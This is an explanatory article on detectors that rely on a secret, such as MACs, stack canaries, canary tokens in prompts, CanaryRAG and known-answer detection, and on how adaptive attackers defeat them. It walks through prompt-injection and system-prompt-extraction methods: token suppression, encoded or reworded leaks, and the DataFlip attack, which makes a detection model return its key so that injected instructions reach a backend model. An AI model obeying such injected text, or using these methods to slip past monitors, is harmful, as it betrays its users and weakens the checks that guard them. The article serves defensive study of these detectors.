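# Detectors that rely on a secret key, and how they hold up against attackers who probe them

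## What is a detector with a secret, and when is it secure?

A keyed detector is a check whose result depends on a secret, a value that only the defender knows. The secret can be a random string, a cryptographic key, a hidden instruction or a hidden pattern. The idea is older than language models. Message authentication codes use a secret key to detect altered messages, and since the late 1990s compilers have placed random values in a program's memory to detect a common kind of break-in.

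Developers of AI systems now build detectors this way. Some put a random string, called a canary token, into text that should stay private and watch for it in the system's outputs. Others use known-answer detection, in which they add suspect text to a model's prompt and test whether the model still returns a secret answer. Developers also use a key to add a statistical pattern, called a watermark, to generated content, and use a key to detect it later.

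A keyed detector uses a secret k to compute a verdict D(k, x) on an input x. The defender picks k beforehand, ideally at random. The attacker picks x, and wins if x is harmful but the detector lets it through.

Many of the AI detectors exist because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads as data, to make it do something its user did not ask for. For example, an attacker might add a line to a web page telling any assistant that summarises the page to forward the user's mail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish this from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to get round the model designer's rules. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who may lose private data or files.

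A detector can miss an attack (a false negative) or flag a harmless input (a false positive). Flagging everything or nothing would bring one of these error rates to zero, so a low rate for one means little without the other. The false-negative rate also depends on who is attacking. Attackers can probe the system by sending inputs and using its responses to choose the next ones. The response may be a verdict, a score, a refusal or a crash.

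An adaptive attacker designs the attack around a specific defence, usually knowing its design but not its secret. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, mark or repeat parts of the prompt so that the model keeps to the user's task. Ready-made attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A false-negative rate measured on a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence about any detector, keyed or not.

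### What the attacker knows

Attackers of a keyed detector can be divided into three levels by what they know. At the lowest level, the attacker knows nothing about the detector and sends whatever has worked elsewhere. At the middle level, the attacker knows the design, which might include the fact that the prompt contains a secret string, the string's length, and what the program compares it with. At the highest level, the attacker knows both the design and the secret.

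*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers in similar terms. Its detector plants canary tokens in passages that a language-model application retrieves from a private document collection. The standard adversary is unaware of the tokens. The adaptive adversary knows that a defence is in place, and may even know the tokens. This second category groups attackers who know only the design with attackers who also know the secret. They should be tested separately, because a keyed detector is meant to withstand only attackers who don't know the secret.

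The usual way to choose among the levels is Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except its key is public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because anyone who builds, buys or steals a copy of a system can learn its design, and picking a new key after a leak is easier than building a new system.

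Hiding the design also tends to protect a system less than one would expect. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues broke into servers over a network without a copy of the server program, using only whether it crashed. They had no information about one of the targets, a toy server that a colleague had written. Their tool took control in under 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes.

To apply the principle to a keyed detector, a tester gives the attacker the full design but not the secret, then measures the false negatives again. If they rise sharply, the protection came from keeping the design hidden. Tests in which the attacker also has the secret measure how bad a leak would be.

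An attacker's knowledge of the design is also distinct from their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, attackers who see its output scores, and attackers who see only its final output. An attacker who sees only the final output may still know every detail of the design, and this is the case to consider for most deployed systems.

### Message authentication codes

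A message authentication code (MAC) is a good example of a keyed detector that works. It detects altered or invented messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key K. The sender computes a short string, called the tag, from K and the message M, and sends it with M. The receiver computes a tag from K and the message that arrived, and compares it with the tag that arrived. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2005) specifies one such algorithm, CMAC, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CMAC's verification step outputs either VALID or INVALID.

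Another NIST-approved algorithm, HMAC, builds the tag from a hash function H, a public function that turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string that looks random. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft standard, give the formula:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

K₀ is the key, shortened or padded to the hash function's block length. ipad and opad are public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The algorithm is public and only the key is secret, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

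A MAC can err only by accepting a forgery. It always accepts a genuine message that arrives intact with its tag, so it has no false positives. Dworkin notes that an INVALID result proves that nobody produced that tag for that message with the key. A VALID result doesn't prove that the key was used, because an attacker may have guessed the tag. A random guess at a t-bit tag is right with probability 1/2^t, and an attacker who can make q attempts succeeds with probability about q/2^t.

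Conversely, if the defender retires the key after q failed attempts and can tolerate a risk r of accepting a forgery, the tag needs at least log₂(q/r) bits. Dworkin gives the example of 1,024 failures and a risk of one in a million, which requires 30 bits. He advises at least 64 bits for most purposes. Sönmez Turan and Brandão calculate that with a 64-bit tag, a limit of 2^24 failures (about 16.8 million) keeps the chance of a forgery to 2^-40, roughly one in a trillion.

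These figures hold only because the attacker learns almost nothing from a rejection. Each one rules out a single tag for a single message, leaving 2^t − 1 of the 2^t candidates. After 16.8 million rejected guesses at a 64-bit tag, all but about a trillionth of the candidates remain, and the rejections are practically useless against a different message. The attacker also can't tell how close a guess was, because a tag with 63 of its 64 bits correct gets the same INVALID as a tag with every bit wrong.

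Seeing genuine traffic does not help an attacker much more. The standard requirement, unforgeability, is that an attacker without the key cannot feasibly produce a new valid pair of message and tag, even after observing many genuine pairs. Sönmez Turan and Brandão cite proofs that HMAC with the SHA-2 family of hash functions meets this requirement against attackers limited to a stated amount of computation. The proofs assume that the inner step of the hash function behaves like a random function to anyone without the key. This is an assumption about mathematics, which is far more stable than an assumption about what attackers will think of trying.

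### Stack canaries

Xie and colleagues modelled their canary tokens on stack canaries, which guard a program's memory. While a function in a C program runs, it keeps its local variables in a region of memory called the stack, near the return address, the location where the program will continue when the function ends. If the function copies more data into a variable than fits there, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls the excess can replace the return address and take over the program.

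In the countermeasure described in *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?* (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024), the compiler places a value, the canary, between the variables and the return address, and adds a check just before the function returns. A sequential overflow has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the return address. If the canary has changed, the program shuts itself down. According to *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019), the idea first appeared in StackGuard. A survey that Depuydt and colleagues cite found canaries in 85% of desktop binaries.

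On 64-bit Linux the canary has eight bytes, but only seven are unknown, because the standard C library sets one to zero, as Weimer (2016) shows from its code in *Stack guard canary massaging*. The zero makes the canary less random but obstructs a common kind of overflow, because C's text-copying functions stop at a zero byte. In *stackprotector*, a patch that does the same for the Linux kernel, van Riel counts 56 remaining bits of entropy, or 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) equally likely values. Each blind guess takes one request to the running program, so at the pace of Bittau and colleagues' attack, around 200 requests a minute, trying every value would take nearly 700 million years.

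Many servers, however, handle requests by forking, which means the main process makes a copy of itself and the copy does the work. The copy inherits the parent's memory, including the canary. If it crashes, the parent makes another with the same canary. *DynaGuard* (Petsios, Kemerlis and colleagues, 2015) describes how an attacker can use this to guess the canary one byte at a time. The attacker sends an overflow just long enough to overwrite the first byte with a guess. If the copy crashes, the guess was wrong, and the attacker tries another value on the next copy. Once a copy survives, the attacker knows that byte and moves on to the next.

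Petsios and colleagues count at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts to guess a 64-bit canary one byte at a time, since each byte has 256 possible values. If one byte is known to be zero, the maximum falls to 7 × 256 = 1,792, and the average is about half that. At 200 requests a minute, 1,792 attempts take about nine minutes.

The program still compares all eight bytes every time, but the attacker no longer has to supply all of them at once. The bytes beyond the end of the overflow are correct because the program put them there, so each request tests a guess at only one byte. A MAC would fail in the same way if its verifier reported the position of the first wrong byte. An attacker could then forge a 64-bit tag in at most 2,048 attempts. Bittau and colleagues used the same method on a different secret, the randomised memory addresses of a 64-bit Linux program. Guessing the whole address at once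 would have taken about 134 million requests on average, and finding it byte by byte took 640.

Attackers can also get past a canary without guessing its value. Depuydt and colleagues point out that some bugs let an attacker write to memory out of sequence, skip over the canary and change the return address directly. The check detects only attacks that alter the canary, so it passes however well the secret is kept.

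### Four conditions

The two cases suggest four conditions for a secure keyed detector. The secret must be hard to guess, and the defender must renew it. An attacker must not be able to learn it piece by piece from the system's responses, or to submit input that makes the system use it on the attacker's behalf.

How hard a secret must be to guess depends on where the attacker can test guesses. Sönmez Turan and Brandão accept tags of 64 bits, and shorter ones after a careful analysis of the risk, but require HMAC keys of at least 128 bits. Tags can be shorter because only the verifier can check a guessed tag, and it can count the failures. Someone who has captured one genuine message with its tag can test guessed keys on their own hardware, as fast as it allows, without anyone noticing. A 56-bit canary is adequate only because each guess needs a live process. Nasr and colleagues apply a similar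 standard to AI defences, arguing that a defence should not count as secure on grounds of computational difficulty if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Even a long secret can still be insecure if the defender picked it from a short list or by a predictable rule.

Changing the key helps only a little against an attacker who must guess the whole secret at once, but it helps a great deal against one who can guess it piece by piece. *PACStack* (2019), a design for protecting return addresses with short authentication tags, gives a formula for the case in which each wrong guess ends the program and the next run uses a new key. To succeed with probability p against a b-bit tag, an attacker needs log(1 − p) / log(1 − 2^−b) guesses. For an even chance against 56 bits, that is about 5 × 10^16 guesses, not much more than the 3.6 × 10^16 needed to guess a whole canary of the same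 length that never changes. A short secret stays weak however often it changes. At 16 bits, about 45,000 guesses give an even chance.

Renewing the canary after every crash does defeat the byte-by-byte attack. Each wrong guess replaces the canary, which makes the bytes the attacker has already worked out useless. The attacker must therefore guess all seven bytes correctly in a row, and the odds return to one in 2^56. This works only if the renewal is complete. *PACStack* warns that when several processes share a key, an attacker can target a sibling process instead.

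Changing the canary at each fork can also be awkward. If a forked process simply switches to a new canary, the detector will raise a false positive and shut the process down when it returns to a function that the parent had begun, because the old canary is still there. Petsios and colleagues' system keeps a list of every canary's location and rewrites all the canaries at each fork. The version built into the compiler slowed programs by 1.2% on average.

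Replacing a secret often can partly make up for responses that reveal information about it, and responses that reveal little can partly make up for keeping the same secret longer. A MAC key can be used for a long time because even many rejections reveal very little about it. For CMAC with the AES cipher, Dworkin's default limit is 2^48 messages per key, which guards against accidental coincidences between tags. A canary in a forking server needs constant replacement because every crash or survival gives the attacker more information about it. Each of those responses carries only one bit, while a detector that returns a score, or a language model that replies in sentences, can reveal much more in one exchange. A secret can also leak all at once. Depuydt and colleagues note that a program typically uses the same canary in all its functions, so one bug that exposes leftover memory can reveal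 it.

The condition about use on the attacker's behalf is the least obvious, because an attacker can break it without ever learning the secret. Unforgeability covers only new pairs of message and tag. Dworkin points out that an attacker can therefore record a genuine message with its tag and send it again later, and the verifier will accept it. In some protocols the attacker can even send a verifier a pair that the same verifier produced earlier. The tag is valid each time because a holder of the key made it. Dworkin's remedy is to put a serial number, a timestamp or a one-time value in every message so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. NIST's rules also forbid using a MAC key for any other purpose, which removes one more way for an attacker to get the system to compute something useful with the key.

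The function that computes a MAC's tag treats every message as a string of bits, so no message can change what the function does with the key. A language model with both a secret and an attacker's text in its prompt lacks this protection, because the text can affect what the model does next.

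## How do canary tokens reveal leaks, and what do they miss?

A canary token is the simplest detector that puts a secret into the same prompt as an attacker's text. Developers use it mainly to protect the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's message and that users are not supposed to see. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that more than 80% of the applications it tested on each platform revealed system prompt content. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the access key to a mapping service.

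The application inserts a random string, the canary token, into the system prompt or a private document, and a program searches each of the model's answers for it. If the token appears, the application blocks the answer, logs the incident, or does both. *Rebuff*, an open-source tool by Pienaar and Anver, puts the token at the very start of the prompt. After a detection, it also stores a numerical representation of the user's message so that it can recognise similar messages later. Vigil, another open-source tool, runs much the same check and generates a new token for every conversation.

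Accidental matches are very rare. Rebuff's tokens have eight hexadecimal characters by default (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), so there are 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible tokens. Even a 3,000-character answer made entirely of random hexadecimal characters would have only about 3,000 places where a match could start, so the chance of an accidental match would be under one in a million. Vigil's tokens have 16 characters, which makes the chance smaller still.

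Randomness protects a stack canary because an attacker who overwrites it has to write the correct value back to avoid detection. An attacker who wants a system prompt doesn't need to know the canary token's value, only to get an answer that leaves it out. A longer token therefore prevents more accidental matches but doesn't prevent more leaks.

For the same reason, a missing token is weak evidence that the prompt didn't leak. A sequential overflow can't avoid a stack canary, but a language model can leak its prompt without the token. It can repeat only sentences that don't contain the token, skip the token because it looks like clutter, or paraphrase the whole prompt.

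The tool's own demonstration avoids this problem because the user asks for the hidden token itself, whereas real attackers usually want the rest of the prompt. In Pienaar and Anver's example, which also appears in the documentation of LangChain, a library for building language-model applications, the model turns questions into database queries. It answers the user's request with a query containing the token, and the check reports a detection.

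### How often the default checks fail

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, measured how often the canary token leaks along with the system prompt. They built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo that could list, read and answer questions about stored documents, then wrote messages that made it reveal its system prompt. Some messages asked for the prompt directly. Others told the model to disregard its instructions, made it begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes, inserted long runs of repeated characters, or replaced letters with lookalikes. Gakh and Bahsi combined these techniques into 11 classes of attack and kept 1,000 messages in each class that they had confirmed to leak the prompt, so a perfect detector would have flagged all 11,000.

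Vigil's default check flagged none of the messages. Rebuff's flagged about 1% of those in four classes and almost none in the other seven. The model had recited its instructions but left out the token that came before them.

Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the token as part of its instructions, so a request for "the instructions" didn't cover it. When they placed the token between two sentences of the system prompt, Vigil's check still caught no leaks and Rebuff's caught only a few. After some manual testing, they concluded that the model ignored Vigil's token because it is enclosed in punctuation that resembles the marks around comments in code. This explanation is plausible, but they ran no controlled experiment to test it.

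Telling the model about the token worked much better. Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the end of Rebuff's system prompt saying that the token was secret and that the model should include it only if someone asked for that text or for its instructions. The check then caught 72% of the leaks on average, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the class of attack. It did worst on plain, direct requests (41%), which a curious user would try first, and on the same requests with lookalike letters (42%).

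They don't report a separate false-positive rate for the modified check, but it can't have been above 1.6% on their 1,000 harmless messages. That was the rate for a combined detector in which the modified check could raise an alarm on its own.

These rates determine how much a clean result lowers the chance of a leak. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a leak. If Vigil's default check finds nothing, the chance of a leak is still one in 100. If the modified Rebuff check finds nothing, the chance falls to about one in 350.

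With this modification, the check works only if the model follows one particular line of the system prompt, and attackers often try to make the model disregard such lines. An attacker who knew the design could also ask for the instructions without the secret. Gakh and Bahsi didn't test this. They wrote their attacks without the token in mind, so even the 94% figure applies only to attackers who know nothing about the detector.

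It's also unclear how well the results carry over to newer models. Gakh and Bahsi measured the canary checks only on GPT-3.5-turbo. Only about 2% of the 11,000 messages worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those models are also old now. A model that follows instructions more closely might copy its prompt more faithfully, including the token, or it might be better at omitting the token when an attacker asks. Rebuff has not kept up with newer models. Its developers archived the project in May 2025, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools.

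### Decoys that look like the real thing

A string that looks like a canary token is easy to leave out of a leak. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a method that addresses this problem for AI agents with access to passwords or keys. The defender plants fake credentials, called honeytokens, among the real ones, keeps secret which are fake, and watches for them in the agent's output.

If there are m real credentials and k fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of catching the theft is

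Pr(detect) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the share of leaked fakes that the detector misses. With one real key, nine fakes and no misses, the chance is 90%. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell which is which. If the real key has a distinctive length or prefix, or if a label shows which key a working tool uses, the attacker can go straight to it and the chance drops towards zero.

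*Caught in the Act(ivation)* therefore generates each fake credential from a statistical model of which characters tend to follow which in that type of credential. The fakes look right, but a clue elsewhere in the system, such as the tool's label, can still reveal that they are fake.

Decoys work well for passwords and keys because a thief has to take a particular string. They are harder to use in a system prompt, where the attacker wants the whole text and can discard anything that seems out of place.

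### Reworded and encoded leaks

The basic check would be unreliable even if the model always included the token in a leak, because the program searches for an exact sequence of characters. If the model writes its answer backwards, puts a space between all the letters or encodes it, the program won't find that sequence, but the attacker can reverse the change and read the text.

A defender could instead compare each answer with the system prompt. This would catch a plain copy that left out the token, but it requires comparing two long texts every time. Gakh and Bahsi point out that encoded text would get past this comparison too. The defender can decode common formats before searching, but a capable model can also follow an encoding rule that the attacker has just made up, and nobody can list all such rules in advance.

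Rewording is harder still to detect, because there is no rule to reverse. A random string has no meaning, so a summary or translation of the surrounding text need not contain it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) count text with the same meaning as a leak, along with exact and near-exact copies, and note that an attacker may gather it over several messages. Their detector looks for suspicious messages and for patterns among the messages of one conversation, without examining the model's answers.

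How much rewording matters depends on what the defender wants to protect. An access key is useless unless the attacker can recover it exactly, so a paraphrase does no harm, but a rule about which customers get a discount is just as valuable when reworded.

Comparing meanings instead of characters might help protect a system prompt, since few ordinary answers should resemble it. It works poorly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where an application searches private documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. Xie and colleagues argue that similarity in meaning can't separate proper use of a document from theft, because a good answer is supposed to convey what the passages say.

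### CanaryRAG

The attackers in Xie and colleagues' study want to rebuild the private collection by sending many questions and collecting the passages that come back. The detector, CanaryRAG, extends the basic check with a second run of a language model:

1. The application retrieves passages for the user's question and inserts random strings at the beginnings of sentences.
2. The main model answers the question from the marked passages, while a program searches the answer for the strings.
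3. In parallel, a second model receives one of the marked passages, chosen at random, and the user's message wrapped in an instruction to reproduce the passage.
4. The system raises an alarm if any of the strings appears in the answer, or if too few of them appear in the second model's output. In most of the tests, the second output had to contain all of them but one.

The program has to search the answer while the model is writing it, because chatbots display text before the answer is complete. It collects the output in buffers as long as the longest canary token and searches two neighbouring buffers at a time, so that it also finds a token split between them. It releases the older buffer to the user only if it finds no token in the pair. If it finds one, it stops the answer.

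The position of the tokens affects how much text leaks before the alarm. With a token at the end of each sentence, the user might see most of a sentence first. Against attackers who tried to avoid the tokens, CanaryRAG detected 94.1% of attacks with tokens at the beginnings of sentences but 88.4% with tokens only between passages, probably because an attacker can copy part of a passage without reaching its edge.

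The second run is meant to catch attackers who tell the model to leave out odd strings or encode its answer. Such an instruction can hide the tokens from the search in the first run, but it is also in the second model's prompt. If that model follows it, the tokens will be missing from an output that should contain them. To escape both checks, an attacker needs a message that hides the tokens in the first output but not in the second. The second run is a form of known-answer detection, because the defender knows which strings an undisturbed model should return.

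Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three applications, each with 500 passages. One held medical conversations, one held encyclopedia articles and one held biomedical texts. They used two published attacks, Pirates and RAG-Thief, which base each new question on earlier answers. Each attack had up to 1,500 attempts and began with ten prompts on the application's topic.

The attacks recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the passages without a defence, and between 0.2% and 8.8% with CanaryRAG. On average, CanaryRAG reduced recovery to 4% of the undefended level, while RAGFort, the next best defence tested, reduced it to 60%. The CanaryRAG figures assume that the attacker can continue after every alarm, so a system that blocked attackers would leak less.

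Two features of the test make the 0.04 look better than it might otherwise. The attacks adapt to the application's answers, but their designers did not have canary tokens in mind. Also, a passage counted as recovered only if the output was close to it in both wording and meaning, so a leak that conveyed the same facts in very different words would not have counted.

The defense barely affected ordinary users. Answer quality hardly changed, and the system wrongly flagged between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless questions. The second run happens in parallel, so it added almost no waiting time, but the system needed 1.9 times as much computation as an undefended one.

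Even a false positive rate of 0.15% can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 99.2% of attacks, as CanaryRAG did against an ordinary extraction prompt, only about 40% of alarms will be genuine. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of questions. With a limit of three alarms in 100 questions, a harmless user would have about a one in 2,000 chance of being blocked. This assumes that false positives are independent, but a user whose work calls for long quotations could set off the detector repeatedly.

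### Attackers who know about the tokens

Xie and colleagues also designed attacks around CanaryRAG itself. In one, the message told the model to suppress anything that looked like a token. In the other, it told the model to disguise its output by encoding or rewording it. Both attacks put the harmless request first and the extraction request after it, in the hope that the second model would do its job before reaching the harmful part. They measured how often CanaryRAG detected each kind of attack, with and without the second run:

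| Attack | First run only | Both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Suppressing the tokens | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Disguising the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The middle column shows how a search for tokens performs once attackers know about it. The search caught nearly every ordinary attack, but missed about half of those that suppressed the tokens and more than three quarters of those that disguised the output. The second run caught most of the attacks that the search missed, but 5.9% of suppression attacks still got past both runs, compared with 0.8% of ordinary extraction attacks. About one suppression attempt in 17 therefore succeeds, which matters if the attacker can keep trying.

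This is good evidence that the second run helps, but weaker evidence that it stops determined attackers. The detector's developers designed the attacks themselves and tested them on only the medical application, one of three. They combined known tricks rather than searching automatically for messages that pass both checks. Nasr and colleagues found automated searches far more effective than ready-made attacks against other defences. The test also measured only detection, so it doesn't show how much text the undetected attacks extracted.

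Xie and colleagues say that the tokens need not be secret, but the adaptive attacks they describe target anything that looks like a token and don't use the actual values. The results therefore apply to attackers who know the design but not the tokens, and the effect of a leaked token remains unmeasured.

There is still little independent evidence. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGLeak*, tested CanaryRAG on three small models, one of which Xie and colleagues had also used, with collections of medical conversations, company emails and program code. Direct requests for the retrieved text succeeded between 3% and 67% of the time without a defence and at most 9% of the time with CanaryRAG, which supports the original result for ordinary attacks. Chen and colleagues' own attack assumes that the attacker has tampered with the model before the victim installs it, and CanaryRAG reduced its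 success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Xie and colleagues never claimed to stop attackers with such access. Neither result shows how well CanaryRAG would work against an outsider who searched for messages that pass both runs.

CanaryRAG also does not try to stop attackers who want only a few facts. Someone can ask one narrow question at a time and get short answers that contain no tokens and look like normal use. Xie and colleagues exclude this attack because it is a very inefficient way to rebuild a whole collection. That is reasonable for a publisher worried about wholesale copying, but in a medical collection, a single answer about a patient may be all the attacker needs. Xie and colleagues advise against putting highly confidential material into such a system at all.

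## Why can known-answer detection be fooled without knowing the key?

Developers also use known-answer detection, the method behind CanaryRAG's second run, to find prompt injections in emails, web pages and other outside text before a model acts on them. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2022 Twitter post by the investor and programmer Yohei Nakajima, and shows that an attacker can defeat the method without learning the secret answer.

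A simpler way to detect an injection is to ask a language model whether a text contains one. In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the model has to read the attacker's text, which can include an instruction to report that nothing is wrong. He considered the idea of protecting language models with more language models fundamentally flawed.

Known-answer detection seems to avoid this problem because a program checks whether the model can still do a trivial task after reading the text, instead of asking the model to judge the text. If the model follows an instruction in the text instead of doing the task, it fails the check, which reveals the attack.

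### How the test works

The system has two models. The detection model runs the check, and the backend model does the user's task. To check a text x, the defender picks a random key k, such as a string of seven letters, and writes a test instruction s(k), which tells the detection model to repeat k once and ignore whatever follows. A program joins x to the end of the test instruction, gives the result to the detection model g, and searches the output for the key:

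D(k, x) = "clean" if g(s(k) ‖ x) contains k, and "contaminated" otherwise

Suppose an assistant summarises a user's unread mail, and one email is a notice that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The detection model receives the test instruction followed by the email. The test instruction is the only instruction in the prompt, so the model returns the key. The program finds the key and passes the email to the backend model, which includes the meeting in its summary.

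Another email, adapted from an example by Choudhary and colleagues, contains an instruction to ignore the user's request and write a reply with a malicious link. The detection model reads the test instruction, then the email, and follows the email's instruction. Its output contains the link but not the key, so the program withholds the email from the backend model. The malicious output does no harm at this stage because the program only searches it for the key and never acts on it.

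Known-answer detection raises an alarm when the secret is missing from the output, whereas a canary token check raises one when the secret appears. An attacker therefore has to get the right value into the output, as with a stack canary. Guessing it is almost certain to fail, because there are 26^7, or about 8 billion, strings of seven capital letters, and the defender can pick a new one for every email.

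### Training a model to be easy to hijack

Known-answer detection needs a detection model that injected instructions can easily take over. A model that ignored all of them would return the key every time, and the detector would never raise an alarm, even about an email that would take over the backend model. But a model that is too easily distracted will fail to return the key even when the text is harmless, causing a false alarm.

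Choudhary and colleagues measured the second problem in Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. Without special training, it failed to return the key for 79% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the kind of text, which is too many false positives for the detector to be useful.

DataSentinel, a detector from April 2025, addresses both problems by training the detection model further. The model is trained to return the key when a text is clean and to follow the injected instruction instead when the text is contaminated. Choudhary and colleagues call this a "strong" form of known-answer detection.

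DataSentinel's developers wanted it to withstand adaptive attackers, so they set up the training as a contest between an attacker and a trainer. In simplified form, the objective is

min over g of { Pr[g(s(k) ‖ x) lacks k] + max over a of Pr[g(s(k) ‖ a) contains k] }

Here x is a clean text, and a is a contaminated text that would also make the backend model do the attacker's task. The first probability is the false-positive rate, and the second is the false-negative rate against the best attack available. The attacker chooses a to maximize the second probability, while the trainer adjusts the model g to minimize the sum of the two, which makes this a minimax problem.

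Training alternates between finding texts that get past the current model and updating the model to catch them. Both steps use gradients, which measure how small changes would raise or lower the probabilities.

This prepares a detector for adaptive attackers better than training on a fixed list of old attacks, but how well it works depends on the search. The maximum in the formula covers every text an attacker could write, and no search can try them all. Even if the search finds no attack that works, there may still be a strong one of a kind it rarely explores.

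DataSentinel's developers reported that it detected both existing and adaptive attacks effectively across several datasets and models. Choudhary and colleagues found support for the claim about existing attacks. They tested DataSentinel against the Combined Attack, a strong handwritten method that pretends the user's task is finished and then tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. DataSentinel caught all 4,200 texts contaminated this way and wrongly flagged only one of 700 clean texts.

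### Getting the key without knowing it

The attacker doesn't know the key, but the key is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. A language model following an instruction in one part of its prompt can use text from any other part, so an injected instruction can make the model return the key.

The attacker also needs the backend model to do something harmful, and both models receive the same text. Choudhary and colleagues' attack, DataFlip, solves this by injecting an instruction to return the key if the prompt contains the test instruction and to do the attacker's task otherwise.

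With this change, the malicious email from the earlier example gets through. The detection model reads the test instruction and the email, follows the injected instruction as its training encouraged, and returns the key. The program can't detect that the model followed the injected instruction, so it labels the email clean. The backend model then reads the user's request and the same email. This input contains no test instruction, so the model produces the reply with the malicious link.

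Choudhary and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the wording of the test instruction but not the key, and can query both models but not inspect them. A keyed detector should withstand an attacker with this middle level of knowledge. Known-answer detection can meet the other conditions for a secure keyed detector: the key is hard to guess, the defender can replace it for every text, and the attacker need never see any output that contains it. It still fails because an attacker can submit input that makes the system use the key on the attacker's behalf, so a longer or fresh key would make no difference.

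### The two-part error formula

Choudhary and colleagues express the problem as a formula for the false-negative rate. Given a contaminated text, the detection model can do one of three things:

- It follows the test instruction, with probability ε1.
- It follows the injected instruction, with probability ε2.
- It follows neither, for example by producing unrelated text, with probability 1 − ε1 − ε2.

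If the model follows the test instruction, it returns the key and the detector misses the attack. If it follows neither instruction, the key is almost certain to be missing and the detector catches the attack. If it follows the injected instruction, the result depends on what the attacker wrote. Let I be 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

false-negative rate = ε1 × 1 + ε2 × I + (1 − ε1 − ε2) × 0 = ε1 + ε2 × I

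The instruction in an ordinary injection is unrelated to the key, so I = 0 and the rate is ε1. DataFlip's instruction is to return the key, which makes I = 1 and adds ε2 to the rate.

The detector instructs the model to return a secret key and checks whether it does. The detector catches an ordinary injection when the model follows the injected instruction instead and doesn't return the key. DataFlip also instructs the model to return the key, so the key appears whichever instruction the model follows. The detector catches DataFlip only when the model malfunctions and follows neither.

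The formula also explains how training can make a detector look better while making it easier to fool. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the test instruction (ε1) | 30% | 1% |
| Follows the injected instruction (ε2) | 50% | 95% |
| Follows neither | 20% | 4% |
| Ordinary attacks missed (ε1) | 30% | 1% |
| Adaptive attacks missed (ε1 + ε2) | 80% | 96% |

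The training cut the false-negative rate on ordinary attacks from 30% to 1%, but raised it on adaptive attacks from 80% to 96%. A developer who tested only ordinary attacks would conclude that the training had worked.

A developer could lower ε1 without raising ε2 by training the model to print a warning and follow neither instruction when it reads a contaminated text. Both kinds of attack would then fail more often. But the model would have to recognise an injected instruction without following it, which is a different method of detection, and the key would contribute little to it.

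In practice ε1 and ε2 also vary with the text, so adding a rate measured with one attack to a rate measured with another doesn't predict how the detector will perform against a third attack.

### How often DataFlip worked

When the detection model returns the key, the output doesn't show whether the model followed the detector's instruction or the injected one. Choudhary and colleagues ran a separate test in which the injected instruction asked for the key followed by an extra word. The detector's instruction didn't mention that word, so its presence in the output indicated that the model had followed the injected instruction.

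When this was tested on DataSentinel's detection model with 500 random seven-letter keys, the model returned both the key and the extra word 94.8% of the time, so ε2 was about 95% for this text. Changing the word made no significant difference. The result also shows that the attack doesn't depend on one particular key, which matters because the main experiment used only the key from the original DataSentinel study.

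The main experiment used seven language tasks. Each took a turn as the attacker's task, with the other six as the user's task and 100 texts for each pairing, making 600 contaminated texts per injected task. Choudhary and colleagues gave every text that passed the detector to four backend models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the detection rates and the attack's success with Claude Sonnet 4, on which it generally worked best:

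| Injected task | Detected by DataSentinel | Attack success without the detector | Attack success with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Correcting grammar | 2.5% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Detecting spam | 5.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Judging sentiment | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 11.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
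| Summarising | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

These figures come from the second version of the paper, whose abstract gives a lowest detection rate of 1.5% and a highest success rate of 88%. Another version gives 0% and 91%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

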